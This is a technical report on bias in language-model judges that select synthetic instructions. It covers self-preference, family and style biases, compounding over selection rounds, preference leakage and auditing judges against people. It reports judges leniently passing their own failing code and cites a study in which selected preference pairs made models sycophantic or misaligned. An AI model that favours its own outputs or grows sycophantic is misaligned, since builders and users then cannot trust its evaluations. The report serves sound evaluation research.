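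Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries and both by Chen's groups. They covered 37,448 comparisons and 54 combinations of judge and dataset. The table shows four combinations in which self-preference disappeared and four in which some of it remained. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended requests, and XSum is a set of news articles to summarise.

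| Judge | Task | Questions | Picks its own inferior answer | Excess (points) | Clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | AlpacaEval | 1,476 | 49.8% | −0.2 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 145 | 35.5% | 0.3 | No |
| Gemma 2 27B | MATH-500 | 99 | 42.7% | 1.4 | No |
| GPT-4 | XSum | 104 | 47.2% | −22.8 | No |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AlpacaEval | 900 | 24.9% | 9.2 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH-500 | 20 | 54.1% | 20.0 | Yes |
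| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 324 | 43.5% | 22.9 | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 58 | 65.4% | 23.3 | Yes |

In all, the excess was significantly above zero in 28 of the 54 combinations, and it was zero or negative in 21.

The control reverses the ranking by size on AlpacaEval. Qwen2.5 0.5B, which had looked by far the most biased, was choosing at random regardless of who had written the inferior answer. The excess was about zero or below for the three smallest Qwen models, then rose to 4.9 points at 7B, 9.2 at 14B and 11.9 at 32B. The larger judges were therefore more accurate but also had more genuine self-preference.

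The paper's headline number, 89.6%, is the share of the measured self-preference that disappears once the judges' uncertainty is accounted for, so about a tenth remains. The introduction describes it this way, and the detailed results support that reading. The average fall from the original figure to the excess across combinations is 89.6% without the four on news summaries and 93.5% with them. The abstract, however, can be read as saying that the results which survive the test cover 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

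The percentage still makes the result look somewhat better than it is. Combinations in which the judge preferred the substitute count as falls of more than 100%, and capping them at 100% lowers the average to 85%. The original figures also include every vote for the judge's own inferior answer, even though any imperfect judge makes some of those errors. For a builder, the excess in points is more useful than the percentage.

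The main weakness of the test is that it counts two answers as "equally inferior" if both lost to the same rival, even if one lost narrowly and the other badly. This probably matters most for the news summaries, where the substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4's apparent bias against its own summaries may just be a correct judgement that the substitutes were better.

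Roytburg and colleagues tried two stricter rules for choosing substitutes on the tasks with checkable answers. The first kept only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so the judge can't have preferred its own version for its conclusion. Qwen2.5 32B's average excess hardly changed under this rule (11.8 points, compared with 11.6). The second rule used only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy, and the excess fell to 3.9 points. For Qwen2.5 72B, it fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points under either rule. Some of the excess that remained in the main test may therefore still reflect a difference in quality.

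### Newer judges

Most of those judges date from 2024. The measurements by Pombal and colleagues, from April 2026, include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they show a much larger effect in one case. When GPT-5 judged code, 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. But it wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, about 20 times the rate of 1.9% for unrelated models' programs.

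To check whether GPT-5's mistakes were just subtler than other models' mistakes, the researchers looked only at tests that both GPT-5's program and one other model's program had failed, an approach similar to the substitute test. GPT-5 still wrongly passed its own program 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's, depending on the model.

This leniency could come from repeated mistakes rather than a preference for the model's own text. A model that misreads a problem when writing a program may misread it in the same way when judging, and so accept the faulty program. Results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company, support this explanation. It was even more lenient towards programs from related models (a ratio of 9.0) than towards its own (6.0), probably because models with similar training share misreadings.

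The effect was far smaller for constraints such as "no commas". GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but this is based on only 32 failures, with an uncertainty range of about 0.5 to 2.5. The evidence is firmer for Qwen3 235B, which wrongly passed 80% of its own failures and 62% of other models'. For medical advice, where the criteria require more judgement, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of 4.6 points out of 100.

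These figures come from judging one criterion at a time. Self-preference was considerably worse when the open-weight judges compared two responses directly on the simple constraints. The researchers suggest that seeing another response makes it easier for the judge to identify its own.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared responses of nearly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored responses to 100 open-ended requests, and the researchers paired those whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They measured how often each of 20 judges picked its own response in both presentation orders, and subtracted the rate at which it picked a given response in pairs written by two other models.

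LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own response in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%. Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses, and three showed no clear preference. Judges that were good at spotting clearly better responses appeared in all three groups, so this ability did not predict whether a judge would favour its own responses.

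However, if most models like LongCat's style, LongCat will often choose its own responses for the same reason other judges would. The baseline doesn't remove this effect because it contains none of LongCat's responses. The equal scores from GPT-5 and Gemini help only if those two models have the same taste as most models.

Żatuchin's analysis does separate the two. It uses data from *AI–AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), in which five models each described products, research papers and films. The same five then chose between each model's description and one by a person. Let y be how often judge j picks the text by generator i. Then

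y = overall average + appeal of generator i + leaning of judge j + γ (only if i = j) + noise.

The second term measures how highly all judges rate a generator's text, and the third measures how highly a particular judge rates model-written text in general. Only γ measures a judge's specific preference for its own text.

The models all strongly preferred GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. By contrast, γ was 1.9 points, with a plausible range from −0.8 to 4.6. The data would almost certainly have revealed an effect of 5 points, but they are too imprecise to show whether there is one of 2 or 3. The five models were released in 2023 and 2024. The paper declares a conflict of interest, because its author runs a company whose business depends on the question. The counts the paper uses are public.

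These results show that a model's bias for or against its own text varies, so a builder cannot look up a single value for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own responses to open-ended requests, but it wrongly passed its own failing code 1.8 times as often as other models' failing code. Differences in how self-preference was measured must explain some of the conflict, and differences in the task probably explain some too.

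### When the candidates are instructions

None of these experiments had judges choose between versions of an instruction. The product descriptions come closest because, like rewrites of one instruction, they were short texts based on the same facts. If those results carry over to instructions, a judge may have a small preference for its own drafts and a large one for model-written text in general.

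**All candidates from the judge.** When one model writes all four train requests and then judges them, each gets the same bonus for authorship, and the bonuses cancel. A taste for familiar wording doesn't cancel, because some drafts are more typical of the model than others. Take this one:

> any trains lisbon to porto 14 may that don't leave at some ungodly hour? travelling with a toddler

It sounds more like a real traveller than "Find me a morning train", but a judge that likes predictable text may rank it last.

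A model that doesn't count "cheapest" as a mention of price when it writes will probably not count it when it judges either, so it can't use a ban on mentioning price to choose between its drafts. Such shared misreadings are a stronger reason to use a separate judge than any preference the model has for its own text. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found no such preference when it offered four mid-range models corrections that a program had verified. The models accepted corrections to their own drafts about as readily as a model that hadn't written the draft, and the 5.1-point gap could easily be chance.

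When the candidates come from several models and the judge wrote one of them, its preference for its own text can decide which candidate wins. The bonus model from the discussion of position bias shows how often this happens if the bonus goes to the judge's own text instead of to a place in the prompt.

Suppose two models write equally well, and one of them also acts as the judge, scoring its own candidates 0.3 standard deviations of candidate quality too high. If the two candidates for each input are uncorrelated in quality, the judge picks its own 58% of the time, and the bias loses about 2% of the gain from a perfect choice. If their correlation is 0.9, the judge picks its own 75% of the time, and the loss rises to 20%. As with position bias, the effect is largest when the candidates are close in quality.

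In *RECAST*, each of four models ranked all four rewrites of an instruction, including its own. If every model moved its own rewrite up one place, the effects would roughly cancel. They would not cancel if the models behaved like the judges that Yang and colleagues tested, some of which favoured their own text while others marked it down. The builder can fix this without extra work by having each model rank only the other three models' rewrites, then adding up the points each rewrite receives from the three models that did not write it.

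### What the remedies achieve

The table shows some of the largest measured improvements and some cases where the same remedy did little or made things worse. The measures differ between rows, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Remedy | Judge and task | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of five judges | GPT-5, code | Ratio of wrong passes | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Panel of five judges | Qwen3 235B, code | Ratio of wrong passes | 0.83 | 0.95 |
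| Rewriting both texts in one style | Llama 3.1 8B, open-ended | Points above reference | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Rewriting both texts in one style | Llama 3.1 70B, open-ended | Points above reference | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Separate verdict on each quality | LongCat-Flash-Chat, open-ended | Points above baseline | 30.7 | 9.2 |
| Reasoning first | Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | Excess over substitute | 23.3 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning first | Qwen2.5 14B, MATH-500 | Excess over substitute | −2.8 | 18.4 |

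**A judge from another family.** A judge that wrote none of the candidates may still favour those written by models of its own family. On code, GPT-5 wrongly passed failed solutions from GPT-OSS-120B, a model of the same family, 12 times as often as those from unrelated models. Żatuchin reports that Awuni and colleagues, who never let a judge score its own output, found that judges favoured models of their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Replacing the judge with a smaller model from the same family is therefore a poor remedy. A judge from a different developer may also be biased, because preferences can pass between models through training data.

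The replacement also has to be a good judge. Going by Landesberg's comparison of judges, switching from GPT-5.2 to Claude Sonnet 4 would lose almost a third of the gain to remove a bias that, in the example above, loses between 2% and 20%. Such a switch makes more sense when the builder wants to compare generators fairly than when they only want to keep good instructions.

Pombal and colleagues tested a panel that took a majority vote among five judges from different model families. On code, this clearly reduced self-preference for four of the five judges. On the simple constraints, none of the changes was large enough to rule out chance. GPT-5's programs still had a ratio of 4.2 under the panel, although GPT-5 had only one vote in five. One reason is that judges make some of the same mistakes. Even on tests that every model's program had failed, the five judges agreed more than chance would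 explain, so several of them wrongly passed some of the same programs.

When the researchers dropped the criteria on which the panel's judges often disagreed, self-preference fell. A builder can also use such disagreement to find the constraints that need clearer wording or a human decision.

**Rewriting the candidates.** If a judge responds to its own style, giving every candidate the same style should help. In *Beyond the Surface*, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both responses in an "attractive" style, which cut the two Llama judges' scores by about 60%. Both judges were base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. The scores were also measured without the substitute control, so part of the drop may be unrelated to authorship.

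Roytburg and colleagues also reanalysed a study that had disguised authorship with synonyms and paraphrases. Of the three judges they retested from that study, only Llama 4 Scout still showed self-preference in the reanalysis, with an excess of 6.5 points.

Rewriting is also riskier for instructions than for responses. A paraphrase could turn "the cheapest class" into "a basic class" and hide the broken constraint from the judge. It would also remove the informal phrasing that makes a request sound real. A builder who tries this should use the rewrites only to compare qualities that don't depend on style, and should use the original instructions to check the constraints.

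**Separate verdicts.** Yang and colleagues asked judges to pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then chose the response that won the majority of these verdicts. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average across the four biased judges they tested. LongCat's fell by 70%, so the other three must have improved much less. The judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better responses. This remedy suits a builder who already asks for one verdict per constraint, but the price example showed that essential constraints shouldn't be decided by majority vote.

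The evidence conflicts on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with their control and five judges on three tasks. With reasoning, the excess was lower in 11 of the 15 cases, including all five on MMLU, but on maths it rose for three of the five judges. The two versions used different numbers of questions, so the comparison is rough. Yang's group found that reasoning sometimes slightly increased the bias.

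Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two judges on the simple constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% with low effort, while the ratio of its wrong-pass rate on its own text to that on other models' text rose from 0.98 to 1.56. This ratio can rise even when a judge wrongly passes less text of both kinds. For example, if its wrong passes fall from 40% to 15% on other models' text and from 40% to 24% on its own, the ratio rises from 1 to 1.6. Reasoning is worth using because it improves accuracy, but a builder can't rely on it to make a judge neutral.

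**Steering.** Researchers can find a pattern of activations that goes with self-preference and subtract it while the model judges. This requires access to the model's weights, so it is unavailable for closed models. Finding the pattern also requires examples of self-preference, and the substitute test is important for choosing them. If most of the examples are really cases of a judge struggling with a hard question, subtracting the pattern may change how the judge handles uncertainty and leave its bias in place. Several of the researchers behind the substitute test had already used steering to suppress self-preference in *Breaking the Mirror* (Roytburg, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Roytburg and colleagues now argue that measuring with their control would make such interventions more effective.

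**Hiding the author.** The earlier advice to leave labels out of the prompt applies here too. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that labelling a text as the judge's own is enough to shift the text's score. Model names can get into a prompt through file names, metadata or a candidate's wording, and a short program can remove them before the comparison.

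## How biased choices change the finished set of instructions

The builder of an instruction set usually throws away the candidates that the judge rejects. This makes a biased selection harder to correct than a biased evaluation, where someone can rerun the comparison later with a better judge. Readers of the finished set can't see which instructions are missing, and a model trained on it never learns from them. Even a bias too small to matter in one comparison can shape the whole set, because it pushes thousands of choices in the same direction.

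### How a small bias grows

Suppose generators X and Y write equally good train requests in equal numbers, and the judge favours X's at odds of 1.5 to 1. X's share of the kept requests is then 1.5/2.5, or 60%. If the builder later has X and Y each write one candidate for every input in a new batch, X's share of that batch is also 60%.

X's share grows if the kept requests help produce the next pool. In *SeRL*, the generator receives problems it wrote earlier as examples, and a developer may train the next generator on the kept set. If X starts at even odds and its odds grow by a factor of 1.5 each round, they reach 3.375 to 1 (1.5³) after three rounds, which is a 77% share.

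The odds multiply like this if the judge keeps or drops each text separately, for example by keeping 60% of X's requests and 40% of Y's in each round. They grow more slowly if the judge compares requests drawn at random from one shared pool, because some comparisons are between two requests by the same generator. If X's share of the pool is p and the judge compares two at a time, the next share is

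p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this loop for any number of candidates. The table applies the paper's formula to the example.

| Round | X's share, each text kept or dropped separately | One of four kept | One of two kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% | 55% |
| 2 | 69% | 65% | 60% |
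| 3 | 77% | 71% | 65% |
| 10 | 98% | 96% | 89% |

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a fairly mild bias. In the earlier example of self-preference, a judge chose its own text 75% of the time when the candidates were very similar, which is odds of 3 to 1. After three rounds at those odds, X would make up 96% of the set.

Adding fresh text from the original equal mix to every new pool limits the growth of X's share. If that text makes up half of each pool, X's share levels off at about 59% in the fastest case. Ferbach and colleagues proved that mixing in text this way keeps the result within a bounded distance of the original.

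Position bias doesn't build up like this if the builder randomises the order of the candidates. It still wastes candidates, but it acts as noise, so X's share stays near 50% in every round.

This kind of noise also weakens other biases. If position decides 40% of the pairs and the judge favours X at 1.5 to 1 on the rest, X's share after one round of direct comparisons is 56% instead of 60%. But adding noise isn't a remedy for bias, because it weakens the judge's sound preferences by the same proportion.

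### Tone, citations and padding

A bias skews the finished set of instructions if it depends on something in the text. In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested which surface features sway language-model judges (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026). They used the data and prompts of CALM, an existing benchmark of judge biases. Each item has a question with a better and a worse response, and each test makes one change, such as adding a citation to one response. The prompt told the judges to ignore the order and length of the responses.

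To allow for verdicts that change on a plain repetition, the researchers sent every original prompt twice and calculated

excess = share of verdicts that change with the feature − share that change on repetition.

If 20 of 100 verdicts change after someone adds a citation and 4 of 100 change when the judge repeats the comparison, the excess is 16. The table shows the excess per 100 verdicts for two judges from 2024 (the first two rows) and five from 2026.

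| Judge | Swapped order | Emotional tone | Citation on better response | Citation on worse response | Padding on better response | Padding on worse response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 | 17 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 30 | 14 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 38 | 29 | 32 | 19 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 29 | 31 | 14 | 14 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 31 | 35 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
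| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 35 | 29 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 35 | 26 | 12 | 17 | 1 |

Order hardly affects the 2026 judges, but tone affects them about as much as it affected GPT-4o. When the better response had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the typical 2026 judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. Cheerfulness reduced accuracy the least. The same tones had almost no effect when added to the worse response, because the judges were already rejecting it.

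A judge's bias about padding can reverse from one generation of models to the next. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded responses, so its accuracy rose from 86% to 95% when the better response was padded and fell to 72% when the worse one was. The 2026 judges are biased against padding, and padding the better response lowered their typical accuracy from 97% to 85%.

The judges in Lukassen's experiment also tended to choose responses without citations. Adding a citation to the worse response raised their typical accuracy from 67% to 89%, and adding one to the better response lowered it to 31%. This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, whose GPT-5.5 judge preferred the version with citations in 86% of comparisons. Lukassen's citations were invented, and some were implausible, so judges may count citations in a response's favor when they look real and against it when they look fake, though neither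 experiment tested this.

Some of these reactions may not be biases. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions, and Lukassen and colleagues warn that it may also have made the responses less clear. One angry answer to an arithmetic problem about two cars opens with a question about whether everything has to be spelled out. Many people would also mark that answer down, but the researchers didn't ask any people to judge the responses.

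A second judge would give little protection, because the 2026 judges tend to react to the same texts. In the tone test, one judge changed its verdict on 81% of the prompts where another had changed its own, but on only 10% of the prompts where the other had not.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested JEV and seven similar judges that return probabilities instead of text. A typical 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much, so these judges are attractive for choosing among thousands of drafts. All eight were biased by tone and position, and a false claim that most people preferred one response also biased some of them toward that response. Averaging over both orders of the responses removes only the position bias.

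### Language

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges, including GPT-5.1, a right and a wrong answer to each of 11,478 exam questions in 15 languages. In one experiment, they paired an answer in English with one in another language and instructed the judges to ignore the language. They measured a judge's preference for English as its accuracy when the right answer was in English minus its accuracy when the right answer was in the other language.

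Most judges favoured the English answer when the question was also in English. When the question was in the other language, the results varied by judge. Aya Expanse 32B still favoured English almost every time, while M-Prometheus 14B almost always favoured the other language. GPT-5.1 judged the answers in only one order, so its result may include some position bias.

Perplexity explained only part of the preference. Its correlation with the judges' choices was about −0.3 to −0.4, and the language itself still affected those choices after controlling for perplexity, especially for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba.

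Judges were also less accurate when both answers were in the same less common language. Two of the open models judged little better than chance in Yoruba and Swahili. A builder who generates four drafts in Swahili and lets such a judge choose gets a roughly random one, even when none of the drafts is in English.

### Which of these effects matter for instructions

Both studies used responses, so it takes some guesswork to say which effects carry over. Tone seems the most worrying for a test of a travel assistant, because real travellers are often annoyed:

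> My train got cancelled AGAIN. I have to be in Porto on 14 May, so just find me something from Lisbon that actually runs!

This annoyed customer's request meets all three constraints and sounds like a real person, but a judge that marks down anger in responses might also reject it, even though only the assistant needs to be polite in the test. Suppose 20% of the drafts are annoyed, and the judge is four times as likely to pick a given calm draft as a given annoyed one. With four drafts per input, only about 7% of the kept requests are annoyed, so the test mostly shows how the assistant treats calm customers.

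A judge's bias about length probably affects the set too. An older judge may fill it with wordy requests, while a 2026 judge may prefer short ones, so a builder who changes judges halfway through a project could end up with two halves that differ in style. A shorter version of a standing prompt can also be worse because it leaves out a rule, and a judge that penalizes repetition may miss the omission.

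Travellers' messages rarely contain citations, but a standing prompt may refer to a company's refund policy. Language matters most if the builder applies one score threshold to a multilingual set. Zhou and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which judges gave lower scores to texts in less common languages, so a single threshold would remove more of those texts. If the builder instead chooses one winner per input, and all the candidates for that input are in the same language, the mix of languages stays the same.

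### Models do better on tests they wrote

If selection gives one generator a larger share of a test, that generator may also have an advantage when it takes the test. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, write tests of maths and language understanding. All seven then took every test, as well as tests written by people.

Since the tests differed in difficulty, the researchers calculated a relative score by dividing each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of models on the same test. *Self-bias* is a model's relative score on its own test minus its relative score on the human one. A model that gets 66% on its own test when the average is 60% has a relative score of 1.10. If it is average on the human test, its relative score there is 1.00, so its self-bias is 0.10.

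The average self-bias was 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. To find the causes, the researchers changed one part of a test at a time. They had each model reword human-written questions, supply the answer key for human-written questions, or choose the questions while another model, o3-mini, supplied the answers.

| Source | Maths | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
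| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Self-bias of the whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The parts add up to more than the total, so they probably overlap, but wrong answers in the key clearly matter most. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it on the test, where the mistake matches the key and counts as correct.

The train requests have no answer key, so the largest cause doesn't apply to them. The choice of questions and the wording still apply, and a judge affects both when it picks a winner. Both had small effects in these tests, but the tests had not gone through repeated selection.

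Combining tests from several generators reduced self-bias the most. In a larger experiment, correcting the questions and answers one by one reduced the self-bias in maths only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests then reduced it to 0.022, and giving more weight to the less biased tests reduced it to 0.014. The full procedure also raised the correlation with scores on the human test from 0.79 to 0.94, but used about 30% more tokens.

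Much of the benefit of mixing comes from dilution, since each model wrote only a fraction of the combined test. Biased selection can undo this by raising one model's share. Suppose each of two models, X and Y, would gain 0.10 on a test it wrote alone, and this gain shrinks in proportion to its share of the test. On an equal mix, both gain 0.05, so the comparison is fair. If selection has raised X's share to 77%, X gains 0.077 and Y gains 0.023, which puts X ahead by 0.054 even if the two are equally good.

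### Judges favour models trained on related text

When the text is used as training data, the effect can reach models that wrote none of it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write responses to the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of responses, then had the three large models judge these "student" models against each other.

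Their score compares two judges. Let W be the win rate that a judge gives its own student, and A the average of the win rates that both judges give this student. The leakage for that student is

(W − A) / A,

and the final score averages this over both students. If X gives its student 60% and Y gives the same student 40%, A is 50% and the leakage is 20%.

| Pair of models | Students based on Mistral 7B | Students based on Qwen2.5 14B |
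|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini, so leakage isn't a fixed property of judges. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, in which case each would favour the other's student as much as its own.

For the first pair, the researchers varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data. The score was still 19% to 22% when the writer had been trained on the judge's output. It was 8.9% when the writer came from the same series as the judge, and 2.8% when it came from a different series of the same family.

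The judges could not reliably recognise their students' responses, but 82% of the time a small classifier could tell which of the three students had written a response. The students had evidently picked up some of their teachers' style. When another model rewrote the responses to remove that style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

In a version of the experiment closer to selection, each large model chose the better of two existing responses instead of writing its own, and the student learned from those choices. Leakage then averaged 5.2%, much lower than 23.6% but still positive. The effect is therefore likely to be smaller when a judge only picks between texts by other models. It may be smaller still if the judge picks only instructions and another model writes the responses, but the experiment did not test this.

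Selection can also pass on traits that have nothing to do with a judge's taste. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) deliberately chose existing preference pairs that made models more sycophantic or misaligned. The pairs had this effect even on models unrelated to the one that guided the choice.

### Loss of variety

Every round of selection reduces the differences that the next round needs. Ferbach and colleagues proved this for the loop in the first example. Let u be the weight that the judge gives a text, here 1.5 for X's requests and 1 for Y's. If each choice is between n candidates, then

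next average of u ≥ current average + ((n − 1)/n) × (variance of u) / (highest u).

With an equal pool and two candidates, the average weight is 1.25 and the variance is 0.0625, so the next average must be at least 1.27; it is 1.275. As X takes over, the average approaches 1.5 and the variance approaches zero. In the end, only the texts with the highest weight remain.

This loss of variety would be fine if the weight measured only quality, but if it also depends on tone or familiar wording, the set loses variety in those as well. Ferbach and colleagues assume that each new generator reproduces the kept set exactly, so real systems may lose variety faster or more slowly.

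The clearest measurements come from images. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an image generator trained repeatedly on selected outputs produced more and more aeroplanes, the category with the highest preference score. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the theory to human preferences that change along with the model, includes experiments on short news texts, and lists a collapse of diversity among the risks.

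**Topic and skill.** Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, studied a system in which one model learns to write maths problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for another. The system penalised problems that shared wording with others in the same batch. Over successive rounds this penalty fell, so the problems seemed to be getting more varied, but they increasingly repeated earlier problems and required the same skills.

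To detect this, the researchers had a model turn each problem into a short program and compared the programs. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels can need almost the same program. When the researchers used this measure to penalise repetition, both within a round and from earlier rounds, the solver kept improving for five rounds, whereas under the original system it usually stopped improving or got worse after three. The pressure towards repetition came from training the question writer, but a judge that keeps picking problems of one difficulty could have a similar effect. In a travel test, requests for trains to Porto, Faro and Braga may look varied but all test the same search.

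Generators often produce little variety even before any selection. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured the number of distinct meanings among 16 responses to the same prompt, counting near-copies as one. The average fell from about 3.4 before a model's final stages of training to about 1.8 afterwards.

A judge has limited gains to make by choosing among one model's drafts. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), drafts chosen this way won 51.2% of later comparisons, close to chance. Win rates were high only when the judge chose among drafts from different models. Differences between models therefore make selection worthwhile, but they also let a biased judge favour one model.

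**Difficulty.** Choosing one winner for every input keeps the mix of topics and difficulty that the inputs specify, but dropping inputs changes it. In the earlier example, dropping inputs for which both candidates failed cut the share of inputs with eight constraints from 50% to 42%. If each new round uses the mix of the inputs that remain, the share falls to 28% after three rounds, even if the judge is unbiased.

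Using more generators helps to preserve variety. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that training data from a wider range of models reduced the narrowing of a trained model's output. A builder can also make variety part of the choice. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) describes a method that first removes invalid candidates and then keeps those that add most to the set. If D(E) is the diversity of the existing set E, candidate c scores

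D(E with c added) − D(E).

Once a set contains many calm requests, the annoyed traveller's message would score higher than another calm one, provided the diversity measure captures more than wording.

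## Checking a judge before relying on its choices

Before the main run, a builder can audit the judge by having people make a sample of its comparisons themselves and measuring how often they agree with its choices. The finished set of instructions doesn't show whether the judge chose well. At a minute per pair, one person can make 200 comparisons in less than four hours.

### The audit, step by step

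For the travel test, the builder generates candidates for a few hundred inputs, runs the low-compute filters, and draws 200 random pairs from the candidates that pass. Both requests in a pair must come from the same input, as they will in the main run. The judge then compares each pair exactly as it will in that run.

People compare the same pairs as the judge. They get the same description of the situation, the same requirements in the same order of priority, and the same permitted answers, including "tie", "neither" and "unclear". If only the judge can declare a tie, some of the disagreement between them will come from the difference in permitted answers. A program shuffles the order of the candidates for people too, and hides who wrote each candidate and what the judge decided.

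Hiding the verdict matters because people defer to it. During the data collection for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, researchers showed people GPT-4's judgement whenever it differed from their own. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of those changes may have been corrections, but when an audit shows people the verdict first, researchers can't tell whether they agree because the judge is right or because its verdict swayed them.

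Finally, the builder reads every disagreement. Some will be the judge's mistakes, some will be the person's, and others will come from a vague requirement, such as one that doesn't make clear whether "second class" counts as mentioning price. If the builder then edits the prompt, the new version needs to be tested on new pairs, because a prompt tuned on 200 pairs will look better on those 200 than on others. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) notes that tools for building judges rarely separate the data used for tuning from the data used for testing.

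Another useful check is to have people compare the judge's final winner with a randomly chosen loser for the same input. If they prefer the winner only half the time, the judge's selection is no better than picking at random by their standard, however well the judge did on other pairs.

### Which pairs to draw

An audit overstates a judge's accuracy if it has a larger share of easy pairs than the judge will see in use. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in ability between the two chatbots widened. If a judge is right on 65% of close pairs and 98% of easy ones, an audit with equal numbers of each will show 82% accuracy. But if nine in ten of the builder's real pairs are close, the judge will be right on only 68% of them.

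A good score on a public benchmark can't replace testing the judge on the builder's own pairs, because a judge can rank high on one benchmark and low on another. Norman and colleagues ranked Llama 3.3 70B fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but close to the bottom on JudgeBench.

The audit should also include discarded candidates. Someone who reads only the winners can find bad requests that got through, but not good ones that the judge or a filter threw away. For example, if a model filter rejects requests from annoyed travellers, the remaining requests may all look fine. The pairs already include the candidates that lost, but the builder has to sample the filters' rejects separately.

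When rejections are rare, a random sample contains few of them. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) avoided this by sampling equal numbers of claims that one of its judges had accepted and rejected. A builder who does the same has to weight the results by each group's share of the pool. Suppose a filter keeps 9,000 candidates and rejects 1,000, and people check 100 of each. If they agree with 98 of the acceptances and 70 of the rejections, agreement in the sample is 84%, but the estimate for the whole pool is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70%, or about 95%. The 30% disagreement on rejections also implies that the filter discarded about 300 good candidates.

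### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose the audit of 200 pairs gives these results, with no "neither" or "unclear" verdicts:

| | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: A | 62 | 10 | 3 | 75 |
| People: B | 10 | 62 | 3 | 75 |
| People: tie | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 92 | 92 | 16 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of pairs with the same verdict: (62 + 62 + 10)/200, or 67%. Some of that would happen by luck. People answer A on 37.5% of pairs and the judge does so on 46%, so two unrelated sets of verdicts with these totals would both be A on 17.25% of pairs. B adds another 17.25% and ties add 2%, which makes 36.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judge covers:

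κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here that is (0.67 − 0.365)/(1 − 0.365), or 0.48.

Kappa matters most when one answer dominates. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who both use the same one of two labels 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, and an observed agreement of 90% is slightly lower than that. A filter that accepts nearly everything can therefore show high agreement without being better than chance.

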